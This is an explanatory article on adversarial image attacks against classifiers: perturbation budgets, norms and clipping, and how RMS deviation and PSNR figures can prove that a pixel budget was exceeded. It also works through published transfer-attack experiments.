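# Bounded and unbounded adversarial perturbations: how RMS deviation exposes exceeded pixel budgets and inflated success rates

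## Adversarial images, perturbation budgets and success rates

An adversarial image is an image deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns a picture a label such as "dog" or "washing machine". The term dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that adding a barely visible pattern to a correctly classified photograph could make a neural network return a label chosen in advance. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every picture in one of the paper's altered sets an ostrich.

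That first definition required the change to be tiny, but usage has since widened. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers to call any input adversarial if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, however large the change and whether or not the mistake follows. Goodfellow points out that if the definition required success, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) likewise call every image their methods produce adversarial. Under this usage, the size of the change and the success of the attack are separate measurements.

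An attack is the procedure that produces adversarial images. An untargeted attack succeeds if the image gets any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label. In Goodfellow's example of a targeted attack, a person trying to get past face recognition into a secure building must be mistaken for someone with access.

Many attacks need access to a model's inner workings, because they compute how its output responds to each small change in the picture. An attacker without that access can build the image on a different model, the surrogate, and submit it to the target model, which is the system under attack. (This use of "target" is unrelated to a "targeted" attack, which aims at a particular label.) If the image causes an error there too, it has transferred. Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer in the same 2013 paper, between networks with different designs and even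 between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset.

The success rate is the share of altered images that cause the intended error. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, define it for untargeted attacks as the fraction of adversarial images whose predicted label differs from the true one. As written, that formula also counts images that the target model would have misclassified without any attack. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, avoided this problem by starting from 100 images that all five of their models classified correctly, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) does the same with 500 samples. Some papers instead report the accuracy that remains after an attack,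 so a lower number means a stronger attack. Liu and colleagues do this for untargeted attacks, and for targeted attacks they report a "matching rate", the share of images that receive the attacker's chosen label.

### The size of a perturbation

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers, called coordinates, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. Each coordinate is usually a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is called a level. Many papers divide these values by 255, so 16 levels becomes 16/255.

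The perturbation is the difference between the altered image x′ and the original x, coordinate by coordinate:

δ = x′ − x

If an attack changes a four-coordinate image from x = (100, 50, 200, 30) to x′ = (103, 46, 200, 42), the perturbation is δ = (3, −4, 0, 12). Researchers commonly use four measures of a perturbation's size, all from the family of norms that *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) set out for attacks on images.

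| Size | How to compute it | Value for δ = (3, −4, 0, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Count the coordinates that changed | 3 |
| L1 | Add up the changes, ignoring signs | 3 + 4 + 0 + 12 = 19 |
| L2 | Square the changes, add them, take the square root | √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = 13 |
| L∞ | Take the largest single change, ignoring signs | 12 |

Root mean square (RMS) deviation is the L2 size divided by the square root of the number of coordinates, here 13/2 = 6.5 levels.

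A perturbation can be large by one measure and small by another. L∞ is 16 whether one coordinate of a picture moved by 16 levels or all 150,528 did, but L0 is 1 in the first case and 150,528 in the second. Conventions for L0 also differ slightly. For colour pictures, Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels rather than coordinates, so a change to all three channels of one pixel counts once.

A budget limits one of these sizes. Work on transfer most often uses an L∞ budget, written ε, which caps the change to each coordinate. Wang and colleagues use ε = 16/255 throughout their benchmark and describe this as common practice.

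### Three forms of attack

Attacks differ in what they do with the size of δ. A bounded attack fixes a budget in advance and looks for the most damaging perturbation inside it. The damage is measurable because classifiers come with a loss, a number that rises as the output moves away from the correct label. With L for the loss and y for the true label, the problem is:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with no coordinate of δ larger than ε

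The natural result to report is a success rate at that ε.

A minimum-distance attack turns the problem round. It asks for the smallest δ that produces a wrong label at all, and this is how Szegedy and colleagues first posed the question. Since the condition "the label is wrong" is awkward for an optimiser, Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty f that falls to zero or below once the model gives the chosen label. They then minimise the sum

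size of δ + c · f(x + δ)

and search for the smallest constant c that still yields an adversarial image. An attack of this kind should nearly always succeed in the end, so the informative result is the distance it needed, as a mean or a median over many pictures. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attack software, note that a median distance and a success rate at a fixed ε do not allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of attack. The conversion is easy if the experimenter keeps the distance for every picture. The success rate at any ε is then the share of pictures with a distance of at most ε, and the median is the budget at which half of them succeed.

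The remaining form keeps the loss and drops the size:

maximise L(x + δ, y)

The objective used by Liu and colleagues included a term for the distance between x and x′, weighted by λ, but they set λ to zero in all their experiments with this method. They started each search at the original photograph and found that the optimiser stayed close to it anyway. No rule limited the distance, and how far the optimiser moved depended largely on the learning rate, which scales each step.

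The minimum-distance attack and the attack with no size term are both unbounded because neither has a hard limit on δ, but only the first tries to keep the perturbation small. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise researchers to report distortion rather than success rate for any unbounded attack. They argue that an attack with no limit should always reach 100% success, if only by turning the picture into a real example of another class. Alternatively, they suggest choosing a threshold afterwards, stating it, and counting every image whose distortion exceeds it as a failure.

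Their argument holds for the model under direct attack. Transfer to a target model is less certain, because the attacker optimises against a surrogate and has no guarantee of fooling the target. A success rate on the target is therefore still informative, but it should be reported with the size of the perturbation.

### One step, many steps and the clip between them

Most bounded attacks on images descend from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed as a cheap way to make adversarial images. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, has one entry per coordinate, and the sign of that entry tells the attacker whether raising the coordinate would raise or lower the loss. FGSM reads off all the signs at once and moves every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction:

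x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues use a simple linear model to explain why such small moves have a large effect. The model multiplies each of n coordinates by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, n moves of size ε shift the sum by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of coordinates while the L∞ size stays at ε. In their best-known demonstration, they used an ε of about one level to change the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

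FGSM needs no separate step to keep it inside the budget, because the length of its only step is the budget. The repeated form does. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many smaller steps of length α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

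The projection Π moves the result back to the nearest point inside the budget. For an L∞ budget, it clips each coordinate to the range from x − ε to x + ε, where x is the original picture at every step. Kurakin and colleagues had already described almost the same procedure as the "basic iterative method", also called I-FGSM. Carlini and colleagues consider it nearly identical to PGD apart from PGD's random starting point.

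How far an attack can exceed the budget without the clip depends on the step length and the number of steps. Wang and colleagues run their untargeted attacks for 10 steps of 1.6 levels, which add up to exactly the budget of 16. Plain I-FGSM therefore stays within the budget even without the clip, and a missing clip would go unnoticed. Kurakin and colleagues take steps of one level, and their rule for the number of steps gives 20 at a budget of 16, so an unclipped coordinate could overshoot by 4 levels. For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues keep the 1.6-level step but take 300 steps. Without the clip, a coordinate that moved the same way every time would travel 480 levels, almost twice the whole scale, instead of stopping at 16. Someone who tested a program without the clip on the short untargeted run and then reused it for the long targeted one could exceed the budget, and the only sign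 would be a higher success rate.

### The valid range is a different limit

Every attack needs a second clip. An 8-bit image cannot hold a value of −9 or 270, so the finished coordinates must lie between 0 and 255, a requirement that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, describes as part of running FGSM in practice. Kurakin and colleagues put both limits into one formula. For a coordinate with original value X and proposed new value X′, the result is

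min{ 255, X + ε, max{ 0, X − ε, X′ } }

With ε = 16, a coordinate that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 84 to 116, and one that starts at 250 can end anywhere from 234 to 255. Without the two terms that contain ε, the formula still produces a valid picture, but the coordinate that started at 100 can end anywhere from 0 to 255. The valid range alone doesn't enforce a useful budget, because it lets every coordinate move at least 128 levels in one direction, eight times the usual budget.

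The two clips are easy to confuse, both in software and in papers. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a library of attack programs in which the clip to the valid range is an optional setting, separate from ε. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises distance and has no ε to enforce, so the method they call "projected gradient descent" clips only to the valid range. Readers therefore have to check which region a "projected" attack clips to.

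### What a higher success rate can mean

The effect of perturbation size is hard to separate from other factors throughout this subject, starting with the first published table of transfer results. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial versions of handwritten digits on three simple linear classifiers that differed only in a training setting, then tested them on the same small neural network. The average distortions, measured as RMS deviations on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.062, 0.1 and 0.14, and the network's error rates were 2%, 35.9% and 48.1% respectively. Larger perturbations transferred more often, but each size came from a different surrogate, so the table cannot separate the two effects. Size was not the only factor, because random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, more than twice the largest distortion, produced an error rate of only 5%.

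Success rates can be hard to compare even when attacks share a budget. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16/255 for every attack, I-FGSM caused errors on 99.6% of images on ResNet-50 itself, against 49.2% for one-step FGSM. On VGG-16 the order reversed, with 36.5% for I-FGSM and 54.6% for FGSM. FGSM also had the higher error rate on the other eleven models and defences, sometimes by less than a percentage point. One explanation is that I-FGSM fits its perturbation too closely to the surrogate. Another is that FGSM pushes practically every coordinate to the limit, while under I-FGSM a coordinate whose gradient changes sign moves back and forth and can finish well inside it. The two attacks may therefore differ in realised size, the size of the perturbation in the finished image, despite having the same budget.

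One attack may succeed more often than another because it is better at finding errors or because it makes larger changes, and researchers have begun to treat distinguishing the two as a measurement problem. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021) found a strong correlation between transfer and RMS deviation across seven attacks. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-image classifiers, computes the size of each perturbation separately from its effect on the target models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* retests transfer attacks under stricter rules, on the grounds that distortion inflated some earlier success rates.

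## What RMS deviation can prove about a pixel budget

Anyone who has both the original and the altered image can check a pixel budget directly by finding the largest change. Readers of a paper often have only a summary figure for the size of the changes, commonly RMS deviation. A high enough RMS deviation proves that an image exceeded the budget, but a low one proves very little, because RMS averages over all coordinates while the budget limits the largest single change.

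### The formula and its conversions

For a perturbation with N coordinates, RMS deviation is

RMS = √( Σ δᵢ² / N )

where Σ adds up the squared changes of all the coordinates. By this formula, 64 photographs that Szegedy and colleagues altered to fool AlexNet had an average distortion of 0.006508 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 1.7 levels. Liu and colleagues call the quantity RMSD and compute it on the 0 to 255 scale, while Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, call it RMSE.

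Since RMS is the L2 size divided by √N,

L2 = RMS · √N

L2 therefore grows with the size of the picture even when every coordinate changes by the same amount, which is why Chen and colleagues chose RMSE. An L2 of 6,208 levels is an RMS of 16 on a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, but 12 on one of 299 by 299, the other input size in their experiments.

Many papers give the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead, a measure in decibels that engineers use to judge compressed or reconstructed images. *A data-driven approach to sampling matrix selection for compressive sensing* (2019) has the formula in its most convenient form, which for 8-bit images is

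PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMS)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and doubling the RMS lowers the PSNR by about 6 decibels. Wang and Bovik (2009) point out in *Mean Squared Error* that, for images with the same intensity range, PSNR holds no information beyond the mean squared error (MSE), which is RMS².

| RMS in levels | RMS on the 0 to 1 scale | L2 in levels (224 × 224, colour) | L2 on the 0 to 1 scale | PSNR |
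|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.027 | 2,716 | 10.7 | 31.2 dB |
| 12 | 0.047 | 4,656 | 18.3 | 26.5 dB |
| 16 | 0.063 | 6,208 | 24.3 | 24.0 dB |
| 23 | 0.090 | 8,924 | 35.0 | 20.9 dB |

The rows for 7 and 12 are typical of two kinds of bounded attack that Chen and colleagues measured at a budget of 16. The value 23 is close to the averages that Liu and colleagues reported for attacks with no size limit.

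The name a paper gives a distance does not reliably show which of these quantities it reports. The "ℓ2 distance" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) is an RMS distortion, already normalised for image size. On the 0 to 1 scale, a value of 0.05 is 12.75 levels if it is an RMS, but only 0.03 levels if it is a plain L2 distance on a 224 by 224 colour image. The attack toolbox *Foolbox* (2017) returns a mean squared distance on intensities divided by their allowed range, so a uniform change of 16 levels appears as 0.0039. Multiplying the square root of that distance by 255 converts it back to levels.

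The RMS also depends on the denominator. *Image Thresholding* (2026) follows the usual convention for colour images of averaging the channels' MSEs, which is the same as dividing the total squared error by the number of coordinates. Dividing by the number of pixels instead makes the RMS √3 times larger. A perturbation with an RMS of 12 would then be reported as 20.8 and seem to exceed a budget of 16 that it may well have kept.

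### Why RMS never exceeds the largest change

Let M be the largest single change, ignoring signs. No δᵢ² can be larger than M², so the sum of N of them is at most N·M², and

RMS = √( Σ δᵢ² / N ) ≤ √( N·M² / N ) = M

The two sides are equal only if every coordinate changes by exactly M.

This is half of a standard result about norms. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, use the full version to carry their theory from one kind of budget to another: L2 is at least L∞ and at most √N times L∞. Dividing through by √N gives

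M/√N ≤ RMS ≤ M

For the four-coordinate perturbation (3, −4, 0, 12), the three values are 6, 6.5 and 12.

If an image stays within an attack's L∞ budget of ε, M is at most ε, and so is RMS. An image whose RMS is above ε must therefore contain at least one coordinate that changed by more than ε. This argument requires only an RMS and an ε on the same scale, with no statistical test and no assumptions about the attack, the model or the picture.

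The same test works on the other measures. At a budget of 16 levels, a PSNR below 24.05 decibels proves a violation, and at a budget of 8 the threshold is 30.07. For a 224 by 224 colour picture and a budget of 16, an L2 above 24.3 on the 0 to 1 scale also proves a violation. Readers can therefore check a paper's budget from its PSNR or L2 figures, even if it doesn't mention RMS. *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, for instance, reports both alongside an L∞ limit.

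Some PSNR figures cover brightness only, a common practice in video engineering according to *Quality assessment of the MPEG-4 scalable video CODEC* (2009). A low value still proves a violation, because brightness is a weighted average of the three colour channels and can't change by more than the channel that changes most. But a brightness-only PSNR misses changes to a pixel's colour that don't affect its brightness.

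The proof also doesn't show what caused the difference between two files. Wang and Bovik note that the MSEs of independent distortions add, provided each distortion averages zero. If an attack makes a perturbation with an RMS of 12 and later processing adds unrelated noise with an RMS of 12, the total RMS is √(144 + 144), or about 17. The final file then exceeds a budget of 16 even if the attack stayed within it.

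### A low RMS does not prove compliance

The inequality runs in one direction only. Suppose an attack moves 1% of the coordinates by 100 levels and leaves the rest alone. Then

RMS = √(0.01 × 100²) = √100 = 10

A perturbation can have an RMS deviation of 10 and still exceed a pixel budget of 16. In a 224 by 224 colour picture, changing about 1,500 coordinates by 100 each and leaving the rest unchanged gives an RMS of about 10, but each of those changes is more than six times the budget.

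Squaring gives large changes extra weight, so one coordinate that moves by 100 levels adds as much to the sum as a hundred coordinates that each move by 10. But a few large changes among 150,528 coordinates still raise the RMS far too little to be noticed. Changing one coordinate alone by 255 levels, from black to full intensity, produces an RMS of only 0.66.

The left half of the inequality means that M is at most RMS·√N, so an image certainly keeps to the budget if its RMS is no more than ε/√N. For a 224 by 224 colour picture and a budget of 16, that threshold is 0.04 levels. An RMS above 16 proves a violation, and an RMS between 0.04 and 16 proves neither compliance nor a violation. For a 28 by 28 greyscale picture, such as an MNIST handwritten digit, the lower threshold rises to 0.57, which is still far too small to be useful in practice.

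Whether an attack that limits L2 also stays within an L∞ budget can depend heavily on the dataset. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) reports how many images from such an attack also satisfied a separate L∞ budget. All of them did on MNIST and on F-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, but only 0.3% and 16% did on two other datasets. These figures depend on how the experimenters paired the two budgets, so they aren't general rates, but they show that an attack can stay within a limit on overall size and still exceed a limit on single coordinates in nearly every image.

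A low RMS does limit how many coordinates can have changed by a large amount. By Markov's inequality, the share of nonnegative values at or above some level is at most their average divided by that level. The squared changes have an average of RMS², so at an RMS of 10, at most 100/256 of the coordinates, or 39%, can have changed by 16 levels or more.

### How many coordinates must break the budget

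When the RMS is above ε, a similar argument gives a floor. Let r be the RMS and p the share of coordinates that changed by more than ε. Each of those coordinates contributes at most 255² to the average of the squares, because no 8-bit value can move further than 255 levels. Each of the others contributes at most ε². So

r² ≤ p · 255² + (1 − p) · ε²

and rearranging gives

p ≥ (r² − ε²) / (255² − ε²)

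If the RMS deviation r is 23 and the budget ε is 16, at least (23² − 16²)/(255² − 16²) = 273/64,769, or about 0.42%, of the coordinates must exceed the budget. In a 224 by 224 colour image, that is at least 635 coordinates.

This is a case of the reverse Markov inequality, which Abhishek, Maheshwari and Gujar (2019) illustrate in *Introduction to Concentration Inequalities* with an exam marked out of 100 on which the average mark is 75. At most half the students can have scored 50 or less, because a larger group would pull the average below 75 even if everyone else had full marks. For a pixel budget, the squared changes replace the marks, and the maximum is 255² instead of 100.

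An RMS of 23 alone can't establish that more than 0.42% of the coordinates broke a budget of 16. A perturbation that moves 0.42% of the coordinates by 255 levels and the rest by exactly 16 has an RMS of 23, but so does one that moves every coordinate by 23 levels. An RMS of 23 therefore proves that the perturbation broke the budget, but the share of coordinates over it could be anywhere from 0.42% to 100%.

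The true share will usually be well above the floor, because a coordinate can move by 255 levels only if it goes from one end of the scale to the other. In a uniformly mid-grey picture, each coordinate starts at 128 and can move by at most 128, so the same calculation gives a minimum of 1.7%.

### Averages over a test set

Published RMS figures are often averages over many images. An average can't be larger than its largest value, so a mean RMS above ε proves that at least one image has an RMS above ε and therefore exceeds the budget. The other images may still be within it. For example, if nine images have an RMS of 10 and one has an RMS of 80, the mean is 17, which is above a budget of 16 because of a single image. If that image had an RMS of 60 instead, it would still exceed the budget, but the mean would be 15.

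The reverse Markov inequality also gives a minimum here. No image can have an RMS above 255, so if the mean is 23, the share of images with an RMS above 16 is at least (23 − 16)/(255 − 16), or 2.9%. Liu and colleagues reported averages near 23 over sets of 100 images, so at least three images in each set would exceed a 16-level budget, although the attack itself had no pixel budget. This minimum is very cautious. If no image in a set had an RMS above 40, the minimum would rise to 30 images in 100.

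The way a paper forms its average also affects the figure. Besides taking the mean of the RMS values, a researcher can pool the squared changes of all the images and take one square root at the end. *Quality assessment of the MPEG-4 scalable video CODEC* describes the equivalent for video, where PSNR comes from the MSE of the whole sequence and not from the mean of the frames' PSNRs. Averaging PSNRs and converting back to levels is a further possibility. For the ten images above, with one at 80, the results are:

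| Method | Result in levels |
|---|---|
| Mean PSNR, converted back | 12.3 |
| Mean of the RMS values | 17.0 |
| RMS of the pooled changes | 27.0 |

If any of these figures is above ε, at least one image exceeds the budget, because none of the figures can be higher than the largest RMS in the set. In this example, though, the mean PSNR does not reveal the violation. If all the images have the same dimensions, the pooled figure is at least as high as the mean RMS, so the lower bound on the share of coordinates over budget also applies to the whole set. A mean RMS of 23 guarantees that at least 0.42% of all coordinates in the set changed by more than 16 levels, but it does not show which images they are in.

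Applying the distortion threshold that Carlini and colleagues suggest for unbounded attacks also requires a value for each image, so an average cannot be used.

### How much of the budget an attack uses

Dividing RMS by ε shows how much of its budget an attack has used. The ratio is 0 for an unchanged image and 1 when every coordinate has moved to the limit. A ratio above 1 proves that the attack exceeded its budget. At ε = 16, the RMS values of 7, 12, 16 and 23 in the conversion table correspond to ratios of 0.44, 0.75, 1 and 1.44.

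Dividing the RMS deviation by the pixel budget makes attacks with different budgets easier to compare. An RMS of 7 is 44% of a 16-level budget but 88% of an 8-level one. The ratio also distinguishes perturbations that have the same L∞ norm. In a 224 by 224 colour picture with a 16-level budget, changing one coordinate by 16 levels gives a ratio of 0.003, while changing every coordinate by 16 levels gives a ratio of 1.

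Clipping to the valid pixel range can leave the ratio of RMS deviation to budget slightly below 1, even when an attack is designed to use the full budget. If 5% of the coordinates start at 0 or 255 and clipping keeps them there, while the rest move by the full 16 levels, the RMS is 16 × √0.95, or 15.6, and the ratio is 0.97.

Like RMS itself, the ratio doesn't show how the changes are spread. A ratio of 0.44 could mean that every coordinate moved by 7 levels, or that 19% moved by 16 and the rest didn't change. A ratio below 1 also doesn't prove that an image stayed within the budget. The ratio is 0.63 in the earlier example, where 1% of coordinates moved by 100 levels.

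### What RMS leaves out

RMS treats an image as a list of numbers in no particular order. The image-quality specialists Wang and Bovik point out that the MSE stays the same if someone shuffles the pixels of both images in the same way, adds the same errors to a different image, or changes the sign of any error. It also weights every pixel equally. They argue that none of these properties holds even roughly for human vision.

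Wang and Bovik compare two perturbations of the same photograph. One adds a constant to every pixel, and the other randomly adds or subtracts that constant at each pixel. Both have an MSE of 400, so the RMS deviation is 20 levels. The constant shift makes the picture slightly brighter, while the random changes cover it with noise. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images, is 0.982 for the shift and 0.403 for the noise. Reporting the largest change wouldn't distinguish them either, because it is also 20 for both. Wang and Bovik stress that the whole family of norms shares this problem.

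How visible a distortion is also depends on the image. When they added noise of uniform strength to a photograph, it looked severe on faces and other smooth areas but was hardly visible in textured ones. They also distorted a portrait of Einstein in six ways, including a brightness shift, blur and heavy JPEG compression, and kept the MSE between 306 and 313. All six versions have an RMS of about 17.6 and so break a 16-level budget, yet their SSIM ranges from 0.576 to 0.987. Shifting the portrait slightly to one side raised the RMS to about 29.5 with almost no loss of perceived quality. A high RMS proves that an image broke a numerical limit, but whether a person would notice or care needs separate evidence.

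### Reporting RMS with the maximum

The largest pixel change (L∞) shows whether an image stayed within its budget, which a low RMS can't do. But the largest change alone can be a poor guide to the overall change. Sharma and Chen (2017) showed this on MNIST handwritten digits in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*. A competition had limited each pixel change to 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale. They dropped that limit and used an attack that keeps other measures of size small. It produced transferable images with a high average L∞ but little visible distortion. Chen and colleagues examine attacks that have the same maximum change but different RMS, and they recommend measuring the strength of every attack by both norms.

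There is also a mathematical reason to report RMS and the maximum together, preferably for each image. The formula for the smallest share of violations used 255 as the furthest that any coordinate could move. If the paper gives the largest change M, then M can take the place of 255:

p ≥ (r² − ε²) / (M² − ε²)

For an RMS of 23 and a budget of 16, the result depends heavily on M.

| Largest change M | Smallest share of coordinates above 16 levels |
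|---|---|
| 255 | 0.4% |
| 128 | 1.7% |
| 64 | 7.1% |
| 40 | 20.3% |
| 24 | 85.3% |

If the largest deviation is 24, an RMS deviation of 23 means that most coordinates exceed the 16-level budget, each by at most 8 levels. If the largest deviation is 255, at least one coordinate exceeds the budget by 239 levels, and the violations may be confined to a small part of the image.

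## Experiments with attacks that have no size limit

The averages near 23 levels in the previous section come from a 2016 study by Liu and colleagues, one of the earliest large studies of transfer. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and their main attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation. They printed the average RMS deviation beside each set of results, so readers can check how much of the attack's success came from large changes.

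The study's five classifiers were VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets of different depths (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152). Each classifier served as the surrogate for attacks on the other four, giving 20 surrogate-target pairs. For targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues hand-picked wrong labels that were far in meaning from the true ones.

### How the learning rate controls the size

With the distance penalty λ at zero, the optimiser's learning rate largely set the size of the change. Liu and colleagues used Adam, a method that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). For each coordinate, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and then moves the coordinate by

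step = α · m / √v

where α is the learning rate. If the gradient stays the same from one iteration to the next, m/√v is 1 or −1 and the coordinate moves by the full α. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero while v is not, so the step is short. Multiplying every gradient by a thousand makes no difference, because the factor cancels. Kingma and Ba conclude that α is roughly the furthest a coordinate will move in one iteration.

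In the first iteration, the averages m and v both come from a single gradient, so m/√v is 1 or −1 for every coordinate with a nonzero gradient. The first step is therefore the same as an FGSM attack with a budget equal to the learning rate α. After this step, the RMS is about 4 levels at a learning rate of 4 and about 0.125 at a learning rate of 0.125.

Over 100 iterations at a learning rate of 4, a coordinate could travel 400 levels, more than the whole intensity scale. The images ended at an RMS of about 23, equal to fewer than six full steps. Kingma and Ba note that m/√v tends to shrink near an optimum, which probably explains the short distance. Once the surrogate gives the true label almost no probability, the loss can hardly improve and the gradient shrinks, but v still includes the large early gradients.

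### Small and large changes from the same attack

At a learning rate of 0.125, the altered images had an average RMS of 1.2 to 1.6 levels. All of them fooled the surrogate, but the target models classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. At a learning rate of 4, the average RMS was 22.5 to 23.8 levels. The surrogate again misclassified every image, and the target models' accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%. Averaged over the 20 surrogate-target pairs, the share of images that fooled the target rose from 8% to 80%.

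Both runs used the same photographs, models and objective, so this is good evidence that larger changes transfer better. The learning rate also alters the path of the search, but Liu and colleagues tried another objective that penalised any departure from a chosen distance, and images made with it transferred about as well in preliminary tests. An attacker who fixes the distance in advance can apparently get similar results, as long as the distance is large enough.

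Whether an attack has a size limit therefore doesn't determine how large its changes are. The run at a learning rate of 0.125 had no limit, yet its perturbations were far smaller than those of a typical bounded attack at 16 levels. Liu and colleagues' FGSM attack was bounded but made large changes, with an RMS of 23, which requires a budget of at least 23 levels. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing how human viewers perceive images altered without a pixel budget, counts an image as an "unrestricted adversarial example" only if the change is imperceptible.

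The sets described below, with average RMS values near 17 and 30, cannot fit entirely within a 16-level budget, and neither can the sets with an average near 23.

### Equal sizes, unequal success

If size alone explained success, perturbations with the same RMS would succeed about equally often. This can be tested with results in the appendix of the 2016 study, where Liu and colleagues tuned several other methods to nearly the same RMS. One was the fast gradient method, which takes a single step along the gradient itself, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient's signs. They also added Gaussian noise, which is random and not designed to fool any model.

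| Method | Surrogates | Average RMS in levels | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | none | 23.6 | 67–86% |
| FGSM | one | 23.1 | 8–46% |
| Fast gradient | one | 23.5–23.7 | 7–25% |
| Adam, no limit | one | 22.5–23.8 | 5–39% |
| FGSM | four | 17.4 | 20–26% |
| Fast gradient | four | 17.2 | 19–23% |
| Adam, no limit | four | 17.2–17.8 | 0–6% |

Noise caused far fewer errors than any attack of the same size. GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 99% with noise at an RMS of 4.9 to 36% at an RMS of 36.5, the strongest noise in the study. On the Adam images, its accuracy was at most 18% at an RMS of about 23. Larger noise does more harm, but most of the damage from the Adam images came from the direction of the change.

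In the single-surrogate rows, removing the limit also gave no great advantage at a fixed size. Averaged over the 20 pairs, target accuracy was 20.4% for Adam, 17.6% for the fast gradient method and 26.5% for FGSM. The one-step fast gradient method transferred slightly better than 100 iterations of Adam, although it fooled the surrogate less reliably.

The largest gain came from adding surrogates. For each target, Liu and colleagues attacked the other four models together. They computed an Adam update for each model at a learning rate of 8, added the four updates to the image, and repeated this 100 times. The held-out model's accuracy fell to 6% or less, with smaller changes to the images than in the single-surrogate runs. Compared with the best single surrogate, the four-model attack reduced accuracy from 19% to 0% on ResNet-152, from 13% to 1% on ResNet-101, from 17% to 2% on ResNet-50,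 and from 19% to 6% on VGG-16. On GoogLeNet, it did no better than images made on VGG-16 alone, which had already cut accuracy to 5%.

The one-step methods gained little from the same four surrogates. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' gradients are nearly at right angles to each other, with average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between pairs of models. A single step along the combined gradient then makes limited progress against each model, whereas many steps can find a perturbation that works on all four.

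The ensemble's RMS of 17 may reflect the step length more than the amount of change the attack needed. If the four models' gradient signs were unrelated, adding four moves of plus or minus 8 levels would produce an RMS of about 16 in the first iteration alone. A lower learning rate might have achieved similar transfer with smaller changes, but the study did not test this for the ensemble.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the smallest RMS at which each one-step image made on VGG-16 would fool ResNet-152. They lengthened the step in increments of 0.1 and recorded the first success. Every image had fooled ResNet-152 at least once by an RMS of 81 with the fast gradient method and 87 with FGSM, about five times a 16-level budget. A longer step was not always more effective on an individual image. In one example, ResNet-152's prediction switched between right and wrong several times as the perturbation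 grew.

When two models both misclassified an image made on VGG-16, they also often chose the same wrong label, in 13% to 40% of cases, out of 999 possible wrong labels. The most common wrong label was "jigsaw puzzle" for four of the five models and "prayer rug" for GoogLeNet. Both are patterned objects, so the models may have been responding partly to a texture the attack added.

### Chosen labels rarely transferred from one surrogate

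Targeted attacks are a stronger test of the size explanation, because randomly damaging a picture is unlikely to produce the attacker's chosen label. In the results below, a higher matching rate means a more successful attack.

| Method | Surrogates | Average RMS in levels | Matching rate on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, no limit | one | 22.9–23.6 | 0–4% |
| Adam, no limit | one | 30.7–31.5 | 0–5% |
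| Fast gradient | four | 30.5–31.1 | 0–1% |
| FGSM | four | 30.4 | 0–1% |
| Adam, no limit | four | 29.7–31.1 | 11–46% |

Increasing the RMS from 23 to 31 did not improve the single-surrogate attack. Its average matching rate over the 20 pairs was 1.55% at RMS 23 and 1.5% at RMS 31, although the surrogate still assigned the chosen label to at least 97% of the images. With four surrogates at about the same RMS, the matching rate rose to 38% on ResNet-152, 43% on ResNet-101, 46% on ResNet-50, 24% on VGG-16 and 11% on GoogLeNet. Gaussian noise never produced the chosen label on any model.

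The one-step methods failed for a different reason. They can only move an image along one line, and few labels may lie along it. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels on a plane through one photograph and found at most 21 of the 1,000 categories, so most target labels could not be reached anywhere on that plane.

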